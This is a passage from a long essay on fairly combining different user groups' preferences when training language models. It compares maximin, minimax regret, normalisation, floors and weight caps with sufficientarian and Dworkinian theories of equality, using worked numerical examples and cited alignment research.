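The choice of fallback is harder to justify for a language model than for two negotiators. In a negotiation, the fallback is what happens if talks fail, but a group's worst available outcome may be a response nobody would consider using. Suppose the model could also answer in a fourth style, w, which gives A −3, B 3 and C 1. No sensible policy would use w, since x is better for A and B and no worse for C. But A's range now runs from −3 to 9, which raises A's normalised reward from 0.5 to 0.75 for y and from 0 to 0.5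 for z. Instead of using y every time, normalised maximin now uses y for 80% of responses and z for 20%, and A's reward falls from 6 to 5.4. A language model can produce gibberish or abuse of any length, so a developer has to decide which bad outcomes to count before normalising.

### Agarwal and Zhang's examples

Decision theorists usually trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed it as a training objective for models that may face data different from their training data. The standard approach, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. Agarwal and Zhang objected that some distributions are noisier than others, and a model can't reduce the loss that comes from noise.

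Their proof uses two distributions of numbers. The first always produces 0.1, while the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, always 0.1 | Loss, 0 or 1 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The standard approach picks 0.6 because its worst-case loss is lower. This reduces the loss on the noisy distribution from 0.29 to 0.26, but leaves a regret of 0.21 on the first distribution, where 0.3 would have been much closer. Minimax regret picks 0.3 and keeps the largest regret at 0.03. Even the ideal prediction for the noisy distribution, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25, because no prediction can remove the noise. Like C, the noisy distribution looks badly served whatever the model does.

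Agarwal and Zhang also gave an example in which minimax regret leads to a worse choice. Three models have the losses below on two distributions, with 0.01 standing for a quantity that can be arbitrarily small in their example.

| Model | Losses | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 and 0.4 | 0.51 and 0 |

Minimax regret selects the second model because its largest regret is 0.5, compared with 0.51 for the third. The second model's loss is 0.01 lower than the third's on the first distribution but 0.5 higher on the second. Agarwal and Zhang say the third model is arguably the right choice, and minimising the worst-case loss selects it. The second and third models have high regret on the first distribution because the first model is perfect there, even though its loss of 1 on the second distribution makes it useless.

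This is the same absolute priority that made maximin objectionable, but given to the group with the largest regret. The example depends partly on having to choose a single model. Using the first model 46% of the time and the third 54% would lower the largest regret to 0.28. A language model's policy can mix responses in this way, which makes extreme cases rarer but doesn't remove the priority.

### Later work and its use in preference training

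To use minimax regret, a developer has to know the best result each group could have had. Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate each distribution's lowest achievable loss during the main training and prove a bound on the resulting error. (Excess risk is regret measured in expected loss.) Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, estimate the lowest losses first and then train, and their method needs nearly the same order of computation as minimising the worst group's loss. Both results rely on the problem being convex, so that every local minimum is also a global minimum, which isn't true of training a language model.

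Mo and colleagues apply the idea to groups the researcher can observe, such as patients from hundreds of kidney transplant centres. They first fit a separate model to each group and then minimise the largest regret. They warn that worst-group training may otherwise reduce to training for one group with a very high unavoidable loss, regardless of the effect on the other groups.

The most recent version also comes from medicine. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) considers patients who have had different combinations of tests, some of which are poor predictors of the outcome. Training on the worst group's loss would keep trying to improve predictions for patients whose tests can't support better ones. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest excess loss, and report worst-group losses up to 79% lower than with existing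 methods. Their model also shares what it learns between groups, so the improvement isn't due to excess loss alone.

In work on language models, this idea is most developed in methods for choosing training data. DoReMi, a 2023 method for deciding how much text to take from each source, gives more weight to sources where a small model's loss most exceeds a reference model's. The groups here are collections of text, so the difference in loss doesn't measure anyone's satisfaction. *DomainPilot* (2026) reports that training the reference model from scratch brings the total computation to three times the usual amount. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) finds that the weights can swing widely during training.

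Preference training has only partly adopted the idea. The adversary that Lee and colleagues use still searches for the mixes of aims with the lowest reward, without accounting for how much reward each mix could have had. Methods for balancing several aims often minimise the largest weighted gap to an ideal point, where every aim would be at its maximum. This has the same form as minimax regret, with aims in place of groups. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) trains an extra policy for each aim to find its maximum, while *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses the best value seen so far. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) also rescales each aim by the lowest and highest returns observed during training, which combines the two repairs.

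Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use "regret" for a different purpose in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that annotators judge a response by how far it falls short of the best they can imagine. Their method uses this shortfall to interpret annotators' choices, and doesn't compare one group's shortfall with another's.

Brodkey and colleagues, who give each group its own benchmark, come closest to minimax regret. In their coffee test, the worst-served group did better under a policy that served all four coffees equally often than under a method trained on the whole population. The ratio of that group's best achievable welfare to the welfare it received was 1.12 under the equal policy and 1.28 under the trained method. Training had raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen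 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The groupwise method reduced the ratio from 1.36 to 1.07.

Unlike differences, these ratios depend on where the scale's zero is set. Under style x, C's ceiling is 3 times its reward, but after the developer adds 7 to both, it is 1.25 times. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the scale in a way that comparisons can't.

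### When a group's ceiling is high

The repairs reduce C's influence because C's ceiling is low. Suppose instead that C's members value style z at 12, with everything else unchanged. Style x now gives C a regret of 11, while A's regret under z is still 6. The table shows the result under each rule.

| Rule | Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | x every time | 9 | 7 | 1 |
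| Maximin | x 60%, z 40% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Minimax regret | x 35%, z 65% | 5.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Normalised maximin | x 50%, z 50% | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |

Minimax regret now gives C more of what it wants than plain maximin does. Maximin stops helping C once C has caught up with B, but C's regret is still measured against the reward of 12 it could have had. Under minimax regret, C ends up better off than A and B but still ties with A for the largest regret. If $R$ is the distance between C's best and worst rewards, the share of z is $R/(R+6)$, which rises to 94% if C values z at 100.

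An intense taste can therefore give a group the control that an expensive taste no longer does. At least A and B now lose only about 9 units for each unit C gains, instead of 47. But someone who rejected Louis's claim to extra resources will probably reject C's too. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, interprets the worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker may have to pay. Whether anyone owes C compensation depends on what C was entitled to. C's ceiling is the reward it would get from a model devoted entirely to it, and no group is entitled to that. Dworkin allowed people to regret only what they could reasonably have expected to have, but the regret in this formula has no such limit.

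Normalised maximin handles intensity better. It gives z half of the responses whether C values it at 12 or at 100, because C's best outcome always counts as 1. C still gains from coming to adore z, because y, which used to be halfway between C's worst and best outcomes, is now almost as bad for C as x and no longer works as a compromise. C would gain in the same way by pretending to adore z, so normalising doesn't make the rule strategyproof.

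The units of reward matter for the same reason. If C's members answered more carefully, so that each gap in their original rewards doubled from 1 to 2, the share of y would rise from 50% to 80% under minimax regret and stay at 100% under normalised maximin.

### Estimating a ceiling for each group

A developer with three groups has to train three policies in addition to the shared one to find the groups' ceilings. With dozens of clusters, this may take more compute than the rest of the training. The ceiling estimates also have to be accurate. In the original example, overestimating C's ceiling by 2 changes the minimax-regret policy from an equal mix of x and y to y alone, while underestimating it by 2 changes the policy to x alone. Konti and colleagues prove that only the differences between the groups' errors matter, so overestimating all three ceilings by 2 would not change the policy.

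Small groups are most exposed to such errors. A policy trained on C's reward model will exploit that model's mistakes, so the reward it appears to reach will usually be too high. Konti and colleagues guard against a similar bias by repeatedly fitting a model to part of a group's data and testing it on the rest. They then lower the estimate of the best achievable loss, by a larger margin for smaller groups, because too high an estimate would make a group seem better served than it is. For rewards, the equivalent is raising the estimate of the best achievable reward. This protects a small group from neglect, but it also gives a small group with an expensive taste more influence than its true regret would.

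A developer who knows roughly who the users are might want the adversary to consider only populations in which the three groups' shares are close to 70, 25 and 5%. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, show that minimizing the maximum regret becomes NP-hard under general restrictions of this kind, so no efficient method is known for large cases. This might be a problem with hundreds of groups, though not with three.

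Even a perfectly measured ceiling doesn't show why it is low. Speakers of a language the model handles badly, for example, would have little regret because their ceiling is low. Konti and colleagues similarly take as given that some patients have had less informative tests. This is sensible when training a model, but those patients might be better served by another test. If C's members need plain wording because of a disability, using regret reduces their influence just as it does for the enthusiasts for ornate prose.

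### What normalising erases

Normalising treats the gap between a group's best and worst outcomes as equally important for every group. Suppose C's members hardly care which style they get, and their rewards are 3, 3.01 and 3.02. The normalised values are still 0, 0.5 and 1, so the rule still picks y, and each member of A gives up 3 units so that each member of C can gain 0.01. Minimax regret would use x more than 99% of the time. The danger is greater when the rewards are estimates, because a group that answers carelessly may have a tiny estimated range that is mostly noise, and normalising makes this noise count as much as A's strongest preferences.

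There are also several ways to normalise. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked people to compare the results of different policies for allocating donor hearts. Such comparisons show how much weight a person gives one goal relative to another, but not the overall size of the weights. The researchers therefore scale each person's weights so that either their sum or the sum of their squares is 1. For one person the two methods are interchangeable, but the choice between them affects how different people compare. Someone who cares equally about two goals gets weights of 0.5 and 0.5 under the first method and about 0.71 and 0.71 under the second, while someone who cares about a single goal gets a weight of 1 under both.

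Any such scaling discards information about how much is at stake for each group, unless someone adds it back from a source other than the comparisons. If A's members need style x to follow medicine instructions, and C's members find z slightly more elegant, normalised maximin still gives each group half of what it could have had.

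## Caps and guaranteed minimums

A developer can also leave the groups' rewards as they are and limit how far the rule goes to help the worst-off group, by guaranteeing every group a minimum, capping the weight any group receives, or blending the lowest reward with the average. For groups A, B and C, these methods lead to different styles.

### A floor, a cap on weight and a blend

A floor is a minimum level of satisfaction, $f$, that the policy must give every group. Among the policies that meet it, the developer picks the one with the highest population average:

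$$\max_\pi \; \sum_g p_g\, r_g(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_g(\pi) \ge f \;\text{ for every } g$$

Here $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. Style x fails a floor of 2 because it gives C only 1. Style y meets the floor with an average of 5.8. An equal mix of x and z also meets it, but its average is only 5.55, so the developer picks y.

A cap on what a group can claim has the same effect. Maximin then compares $\min(r_g, c)$ instead of $r_g$, so it ignores any gains above $c$, and the population average breaks ties. With $c = 2$, styles y and z tie, and y wins on the average. The cap and the floor give the same result if some policy gives every group at least $c$.

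A cap on weight restricts the imaginary adversary instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_\alpha \; \sum_g \alpha_g\, r_g(\pi), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_g \le k\,p_g, \quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

The number $k$ is the highest leverage any group can have. If $k = 4$, C gets at most 20% of the weight, and the adversary puts the other 80% on B. Style x then scores $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 7 = 5.8$, y scores 5.2 and z scores 3, so the rule chooses x again. In effect, it maximises the average reward of the worst-off quarter of the population, which under x means all of C and four fifths of B. Style y becomes the best choice only when $k$ exceeds 10, and z only when it exceeds 15.

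Ramesh and colleagues propose a blend for developers who worry that Group Robust Preference Optimization will harm average performance. They define it for training losses. For rewards, it becomes

$$\max_\pi \; (1-\chi) \sum_g p_g\, r_g(\pi) + \chi \min_g r_g(\pi)$$

The trade-off parameter $\chi$ runs from 0, which is plain averaging, to 1, which is maximin. Style x scores $8.1 - 7.1\chi$, y scores $5.8 - 3.8\chi$ and z scores 3. Style x wins when $\chi$ is below about 0.70, y wins between about 0.70 and 0.74, and z wins above 0.74. The range for y is so narrow that a small change in $\chi$ can move the policy from A's favourite style to C's. If the developer weights the three groups equally in the average instead of by size, y takes over at 0.5 and z at 0.625. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

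The same rules are worth applying to group D, the neglected group that would get 9 from style v with almost no loss to A and B.

| Rule | Policy for A, B and C | Policy for A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | x | x, v or any mix of them |
| Floor of 2 | y | any mix of x and v with at least 12.5% v |
| Cap on weight, $k = 4$ | x | v 73%, x 27% |
| Blend, $\chi = 0.5$ | x | v 73%, x 27% |
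| Maximin | z | v 73%, x 27% |

The cap on weight and the blend both help D as much as maximin does, without accommodating C. The adversary needs to put only 2% of the weight on D to hold the policy at 73% v, so a 20% cap doesn't change the result for D. To make z the best style, it would have to put 75% on C, which the cap prevents. The floor, by contrast, moves the policy a long way for C but is satisfied when D gets 2 out of a possible 9.

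The cap on weight removes much of the protection for very small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and $k = 4$, a gain of 1 for everybody else outweighs any loss below 249 for each of its members, compared with 999 under averaging. The blend keeps more of this protection, because with $\chi = 0.5$ the worst-off group gets at least half of the weight whatever its size. But a group of 0.1% can then have a leverage of about 500.

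A cap on weight also limits what a small group can gain by exaggerating, since C can't get more than 20% however miserable it claims to be. C can't gain by splitting into factions either, because the factions' caps add up to C's original cap. But the cap doesn't stop a larger group like B from taking all the weight, since four times B's share is 100%.

### Having enough

A separate moral theory supports the floor. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues in *On Inequality* (2015) that economic equality has no particular moral importance: "What is morally important is that each should have enough." He thinks that once everyone has enough, it does not matter that some people are richer than others. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people have enough when they can lead lives they could reasonably regard as satisfying.

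This view, called sufficientarianism, offers a plausible answer to the claret drinker, since under it people who already have enough have no claim to more, even if they are less satisfied than their neighbours. It also explains why a developer might protect C only up to some level, whereas under maximin the developer would continue for as long as C remained worst off.

*How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises the philosopher Paula Casal's distinction between two theses, which organises most of the debate. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, and the negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements don't matter. Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority, but can't replace them. D's position supports her conclusion, because a policy that leaves D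 at 2 when 9 is available with almost no loss elsewhere has gone wrong, even if 2 is enough.

Another philosopher, Liam Shields, weakens the negative thesis. On his view, the reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but don't disappear. Timmer (2021) observes that both defenders and critics define sufficientarianism by combining two of three such theses. A developer who sets a floor and then maximises the average accepts the positive thesis and adds a utilitarian rule from outside the theory for everything above the threshold.

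### Where to put the threshold

The standard objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Raising the floor from 1 to 2 lowers the population average by 0.23 for every tenth of a unit, and raising it from 2 to 3 lowers the average by 0.28 per tenth. Nothing about C's life changes at 2, which is just what style y happens to give. Yet a group at 1.99 takes priority over any gain to anyone else, and it loses that priority entirely at 2.

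A low threshold permits large inequalities above it, as D found. A high threshold leads to the problem described in Widerquist's *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010). Rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below the threshold. If small benefits to people above it count for nothing while anyone is below it, a society would spend all it could spare on harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume more than the minimum.

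The dial between styles x and z follows the same pattern. With a floor of 2 for C, the dial stops at 0.29 and each member of A gets a reward of 7.2. With a floor of 2.9, it stops at 0.78 and each member of A gets 4.3. Raising the floor by another 0.09, to 2.99, lowers A's reward by a further 0.9. As the floor approaches C's ceiling of 3, everybody else's reward falls towards 3 as well.

A softer rule would count gains below the threshold more heavily without giving them absolute priority. This fits Shields's view, but C is so small that the weight would have to be very large. With a threshold of 2, each unit C gains below it would have to count 47 times as much as a unit for anyone else before y beat x.

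Developers have ways to choose thresholds. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets a minimum harmlessness score and describes the choice as not particularly difficult in practice. With one reward model, more than 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 were harmless, so −12 was a sensible minimum. The researchers suggest using GPT-4's judgments to find such a point and refining it with human feedback. This works because people can judge whether a response is harmless without looking at its score. A minimum for a group would depend on whether its members find a response good enough, and enthusiasts for ornate prose may honestly say that nothing the model writes is.

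Frankfurt's standard has the same weakness. According to Chung's *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), having enough means reasonable contentment, which may vary with a person's aims and circumstances. Louis is not content without claret, so whether he has enough depends on whether his discontent is reasonable, which was the original dispute.

An absolute floor also needs a fixed zero for the reward scale, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, which studies a floor for one protected group. The comparisons fit equally well if the developer adds 7 to all of C's fitted rewards, but a floor of 2 then has no effect. Latham and Moharrami mention a floor on the improvement over the reference model as an alternative that avoids this problem. If the reference model uses the three styles equally often,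 a rule that no group may do worse than under that model selects y. However, this rule guarantees each group only what it already gets from the reference model.

A developer could define the minimum as a list of things every user must be able to get, such as a correct dose in words they can follow, rather than as a reward level. Under style x, people who understand plain prose but dislike it would then have enough, even though their reward is 1, while people who can't follow it would not. This uses Scanlon's urgency criterion as a floor. It seems the most defensible version of a guaranteed minimum, although the developer has to find out which users can follow which wording.

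### A floor that C cannot reach

Now suppose the developer decides that 4 is enough. C's ceiling is 3, so no policy meets the floor.

Latham and Moharrami's method shows what happens if nobody notices. It enforces the floor with a multiplier $\lambda$ on the protected group's reward $r_2$, which it adds to the main population's reward $r_1$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \lambda\, r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

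As with limits on harm, $\lambda$ rises while the policy misses the requirement. If C is the protected group and its floor is 4, $\lambda$ rises until it reaches the developer's limit, and the policy moves closer and closer to C's favourite. The method's guarantees therefore require a policy that exceeds the floor by some margin. A cautious version first searches for such a policy, allowing for errors in the estimated rewards, and stops with a warning if it can't find one.

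One option after the warning is to lower the floor for everyone. The highest floor all three groups can have is 3, and only style z meets it, so setting the floor there restores maximin. A floor of 2 selects y, but it lowers A and B's guarantee from 4 to 2 because of what C wants.

The developer could also lower the floor for C alone. If A and B keep their floor of 4, C can get at most 2.67, so floors can also protect a majority against an expensive taste. But the developer has to explain why C is entitled to less, and the explanation depends on why C's members want plain wording, even though the rewards are identical either way. If they are enthusiasts, the developer can answer, as Dworkin does, that they may not take other people's fair shares to satisfy a taste they endorse. If they need plain wording because of a disability, the developer would be promising disabled people less because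 they are harder to serve.

A developer who uses a formula still makes this choice, though it may be harder to see. Suppose the developer follows Brodkey and colleagues in comparing each group with its own best result, or ceiling, and guarantees every group the same share of that ceiling. The largest share that can be guaranteed is two thirds, which requires choosing y. The floors are then 6 for A, 4.67 for B and 2 for C. C's floor is low because its ceiling is low, regardless of why the ceiling is low.

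Latham and Moharrami used a different fraction in an experiment on about 74,000 pairs of responses, labelled separately for safety and helpfulness. They maximised safety and set the floor for helpfulness 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the best available. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and safety improved too. Safety and helpfulness are criteria, not groups of people, and the researchers say the threshold is not an externally calibrated welfare floor. Applying the same formula to C would set its floor at 2.7, so the policy would use style z for 70% of responses and leave A and B with 3.9 each.

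The last option is to keep the floor at 4, accept that the policy violates it, and get as close to it as possible. The result depends heavily on how closeness is defined.

| Quantity to minimise | Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups below 4 (ties broken by average) | x | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum of the groups' shortfalls | y 33%, z 67% | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Sum of the squared shortfalls | y 26%, z 74% | 3.79 | 3.79 | 2.74 |
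| Largest shortfall | z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Counting groups ignores C, because nothing can bring it up to 4. The same rule would favour lifting someone from just below the threshold over greatly helping someone far below it. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) notes that many philosophers, including some who defend sufficiency, openly reject counting as a guide to redistribution. Minimising the largest shortfall is maximin again. The rules in the rows between these two differ on how much A and B should give up for a claim that nobody can fully meet, although the floor was supposed to settle that question.

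### Aiming for a target set

*Projection Optimization* uses squared shortfalls. It treats the rewards for several objectives, or several groups, as the coordinates of a point, and defines a target set of acceptable points. In the version closest to maximin, a point is acceptable if every coordinate is at least $c$:

$$W_c = \{\,z : \min_i z_i \ge c\,\}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \; d\big(S(\pi),\, W_c\big)$$

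Here $S(\pi)$ lists the policy's rewards, less the penalty for leaving the reference model, and $d$ is straight-line distance. In the practical version, the developer trains one policy per objective, then repeatedly combines the policies using the current weights, measures the rewards, finds the nearest acceptable point, and shifts the weights towards the objectives that fall short. For A, B and C with a target of 4 and no penalty, the weights would settle at 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%, so C would have a leverage of 15.

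A theorem in the paper links this to maximin. If $c^*$ is the highest minimum any policy can achieve, $c$ is the target and there are $m$ objectives, the method's lowest reward is at least $c^* - (\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c^* - c|$. This guarantee is good when the target is close to $c^*$ but weakens quickly as the gap grows. With three groups, a target of 4 and an achievable minimum of 3, the worst-off group is guaranteed only 0.27, although it gets 2.74 in the example. If the target is too low, such as 2, y and z are both at distance zero, so the method does not favor y.

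Unreachable targets occurred in the experiments, which used Llama 2 7B, an open model, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. In one test, harmlessness and humour both had a target of 1.5. The method scored 1.10 and 1.30, while MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.53 and 1.15 and so had the higher minimum. In another test, harmlessness and helpfulness both had a target of 0.5. The method scored 0.03 and 0.50, better on both than MaxMin-RLHF, which scored −0.14 and 0.39.

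The researchers then simulated two groups with different target sets and compared their method with a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in ten tests. Their method came closer to satisfying both groups in seven, but neither method fully satisfied both groups in any test, so a developer who had guaranteed these minimums to real users would have broken the guarantee every time. The researchers call their method relatively stable and better, and that is fair for the harmlessness and helpfulness tests, where it did better in four out of five.

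### Minimums for how well the data represent people

*Who Should We Listen to More?* applies the minimum earlier, when a developer decides whose feedback to pay for. AI models can predict which response a person would prefer, but much more accurately for some people than for others. The developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses predictions for the rest. A person's score is 1 minus the average squared error in their labels, and a comparison with a human label has zero error.

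The researchers consider a minimum average score for each group and prove that maximising the overall average can miss minimums that the budget could have met. Suppose two people have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, with one comparison each, and the developer can buy one label. The minimums are 1 for the first person and 0.4 for the second. Buying the first person's label raises their score to 1, which meets both minimums and gives an average of 0.7. Buying the second person's label gives an average of 0.9, so maximising the average means buying the second label and leaving the first person at 0.8, below their minimum. The researchers also prove that when the groups don't overlap and the minimums are achievable, there are fixed group weights under which some best allocation meets every minimum.

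Guaranteed minimums are much easier to meet in this setting than under a shared policy. Everyone's maximum is 1, because anyone can be represented perfectly with enough labels. Someone whose preferences are hard to predict only needs more labels, which the developer can divide among people as Dworkin's society divides money. A minimum is unreachable only when the label budget is too small.

The experiments vary people's weights and do not impose minimums. The method picks the labels that add most to a weighted measure of welfare. One setting weights everyone equally, and the other doubles the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population and adds priority for people the data represent badly. The table shows percentage scores for simulated people from Africa.

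| Human labels | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20%, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, with both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring the priority group left everyone else only slightly worse off here, partly because the extra concern for badly represented people limited the group's advantage. When the researchers doubled the group's weight without that concern, the group received more than a third of all the labels.

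The researchers then trained policies on the labels. With both priorities and 20% human labels, the policies achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have produced. The choice of priorities hardly affected the result. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings, no measure for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 percentage points, whereas choosing labels by this method instead of at random improved results by at least 0.37 points. Better data helped the trained model serve people in general, but a group's large advantage in the data almost disappeared from the model's behaviour.

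## Giving groups equal influence instead of equal satisfaction

A developer who sets a floor or caps a group's weight still has to measure how satisfied each group is. In the second part of *What Is Equality?*, also published in 1981, Dworkin argued for equality of resources instead of equality of satisfaction. Under this theory, a society should transfer resources between people until no further transfer would make their shares more equal. Someone with an expensive taste gets the same share as everybody else and has to satisfy the taste from it.

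### The auction and the envy test

It isn't obvious when a share of vineyards equals a share of fishing boats. Dworkin's answer was to imagine castaways who divide up an island by auction. As Williams and Otsuka describe it in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to spend, and the castaways keep dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test because nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's, since they could have bid for that one with the same money.

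Suppose Louis and four other castaways have 100 clamshells each, and the island has 16 bottles of claret. Louis spends everything on claret, and the others spend 15 each on it. The price is then 10 clamshells a bottle, and Louis gets 10 bottles. If the others come to like claret and spend 55 each, the price doubles and Louis gets only 5. He may now be the least satisfied person on the island, but his share of the island's goods is still worth as much as everyone else's.

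Dworkin measured what a person takes from society by "asking how important, in fact, that resource is for others" (quoted in Mises Wire). Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2022), a page of course notes, gives the example of a tiny flat in Manhattan worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming. According to the notes, if everyone got what they needed to be satisfied, each person's share would depend only on their own wants, not on anyone else's interests.

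### Insurance against bad luck

The castaways won't stay equal for long, because crops fail and people fall ill. Dworkin accepted inequalities that come from option luck, which is how the gambles people choose to take turn out. He wanted society to correct for brute luck, which comes from risks people had no choice about. The chance to buy insurance turns brute luck into option luck, since someone who could have insured a house against earthquakes but spent the money on a holiday has chosen to gamble.

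Nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with. Dworkin therefore asked what cover people would buy if they had equal wealth and knew how common the disability was, but not whether they had it. The government would collect the average premium through taxes and pay the benefit to everyone with the disability. According to *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, these imaginary buyers know their own ambitions and what those cost, so they can't insure against a love of plovers' eggs.

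This is a way to limit what a society spends on people who are very hard to help. Suppose everyone who would otherwise belong to group A has a 5% chance of a disability that would give them C's rewards. Moving the shared policy from style x to style z would offer them a 5% chance of gaining 2 and a 95% chance of losing 6. Few people would buy that insurance. Many more would pay a small premium for a separate version of the model that uses plain wording, or insist on plain wording for doses of medicine, where misunderstanding could kill them.

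One objection in the course notes from Pomona College is that people who never bought a policy have not taken a gamble. Another is that the average policy might pay too little for a disabled person to have decent housing and food. Otsuka's more radical objection is that people who go blind with only partial insurance still envy the sighted. He argues that if equality requires removing this envy, it requires enormous transfers and, in a world like ours, "mutually shared misery". Dworkin replied that people should be equally placed before anyone knows who will be unlucky, not afterwards.

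Otsuka then imagines that researchers discover a cheap cure for a dreadful, previously untreatable illness. He thinks the discovery brings society closer to equality, while Dworkin thinks people who could insure on equal terms were already equal. Williams, who defends Dworkin, suggests that the two mean different things by justice. Under a theory meant to guide decisions, misfortunes nobody can change are not unjust, but people can still regret them and hope for a cure. A developer can take the same view of C's low ceiling. It may be fair to refuse to impose style z on everyone, but it is still worth looking for a style that would suit C better.

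### An equal share of one policy

An auction works for goods that people can own separately. When one policy serves everybody, all users receive the same bundle, so nobody can prefer another person's. Every shared policy therefore passes the envy test, including one that ignores C, and the test can't help a developer choose between shared policies.

Dworkin discussed how to distribute privately owned goods and set political power aside, although he admitted that the two are connected. He wrote that someone with no say in whether a cherished landscape is polluted is poorer than someone with an important say. A shared policy is more like the landscape than like a private good such as claret, so the resource to divide equally is influence over the policy.

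Equal votes are one way to give groups equal influence, but if the most popular style wins every time, A and B decide everything and C's votes never matter. Because a policy is a set of probabilities, a developer can instead divide the probability among people. Aziz and colleagues treat each of $n$ people as owning $1/n$ of the decision. Their individual fair share requirement gives everyone an outcome they like at least $1/n$ of the time. A stronger requirement, unanimous fair share, lets people with identical preferences pool their shares, so that a like-minded 10% of the population gets an outcome it likes at least 10% of the time.

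A developer could also draw one person at random and train the whole model to suit them. Everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, but only the person chosen would have any influence. Dworkin wouldn't have accepted such a lottery for the clamshells that serve as money in his auction. He said the auction would have no appeal if the castaways had come ashore with different amounts of money, and Otsuka notes that random differences would be just as unequal. Mixing styles from one response to the next gives each person an actual share of influence rather than just a chance at it.

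### The conditional utilitarian rule

Aziz and colleagues recommend a rule that respects these shares. In a case adapted from one of their examples, a club with five members has to divide its meetings between four evenings.

| Evening | Members who can attend |
|---|---|
| Monday | 3 and 4 |
| Tuesday | 3 and 5 |
| Wednesday | 1 and 4 |
| Thursday | 1, 2 and 5 |

The conditional utilitarian rule works as follows.

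1. Give each member control of a fifth of the meetings.
2. Among the evenings that suit a member, find those that suit the most people.
3. Divide that member's fifth equally between those evenings.
4. Add up the results for all members.

Members 1, 2 and 5 put their fifths on Thursday. Member 3 can attend on Monday and Tuesday, which each suit two people, so Member 3 splits a fifth between them. Member 4 does the same with Monday and Wednesday. The club therefore holds 60% of its meetings on Thursday, 20% on Monday and 10% on each of the other evenings. Members 3 and 4 can attend 30% of the meetings, and everyone else can attend at least 60%.

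The rule is strategyproof, meaning that people can't gain by misreporting what they like. Their own shares already go to outcomes they like, so they could gain only by changing where other people's shares go. If they hide that they like an outcome, it looks less popular, and other people's shares may move away from an outcome that benefits them. If they pretend to like an outcome, they may attract other people's shares to something they don't want. Voting also always helps people who aren't already fully satisfied, whereas under leximin, someone who has the same preferences as another voter can abstain without changing the result.

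This protection covers only lies by one person acting alone. If members 3 and 4 both claim they can attend only on Monday, the club meets 40% of the time on Monday and 60% on Thursday. Each of them can then attend 40% of the meetings instead of 30%. Neither would have gained by lying alone, because each lie helps only the other person.

The rule can also produce a schedule that could be improved for some people without hurting anyone. If the club split its Tuesday and Wednesday meetings equally between Monday and Thursday, member 2 could attend 70% of the meetings instead of 60%, and nobody would lose. Aziz and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Duddy that this can't happen with four people or fewer, and their own simulations found little inefficiency in small populations. The worst case gets worse as the population grows. For 1,000 people, they construct a case in which everyone could be about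 3.5 times as satisfied, and they prove that the figure can't exceed about 3.7.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that any strategyproof rule that guarantees individual fair shares must have some loss of this kind. The table shows which properties each rule has.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Individual fair share | Unanimous fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
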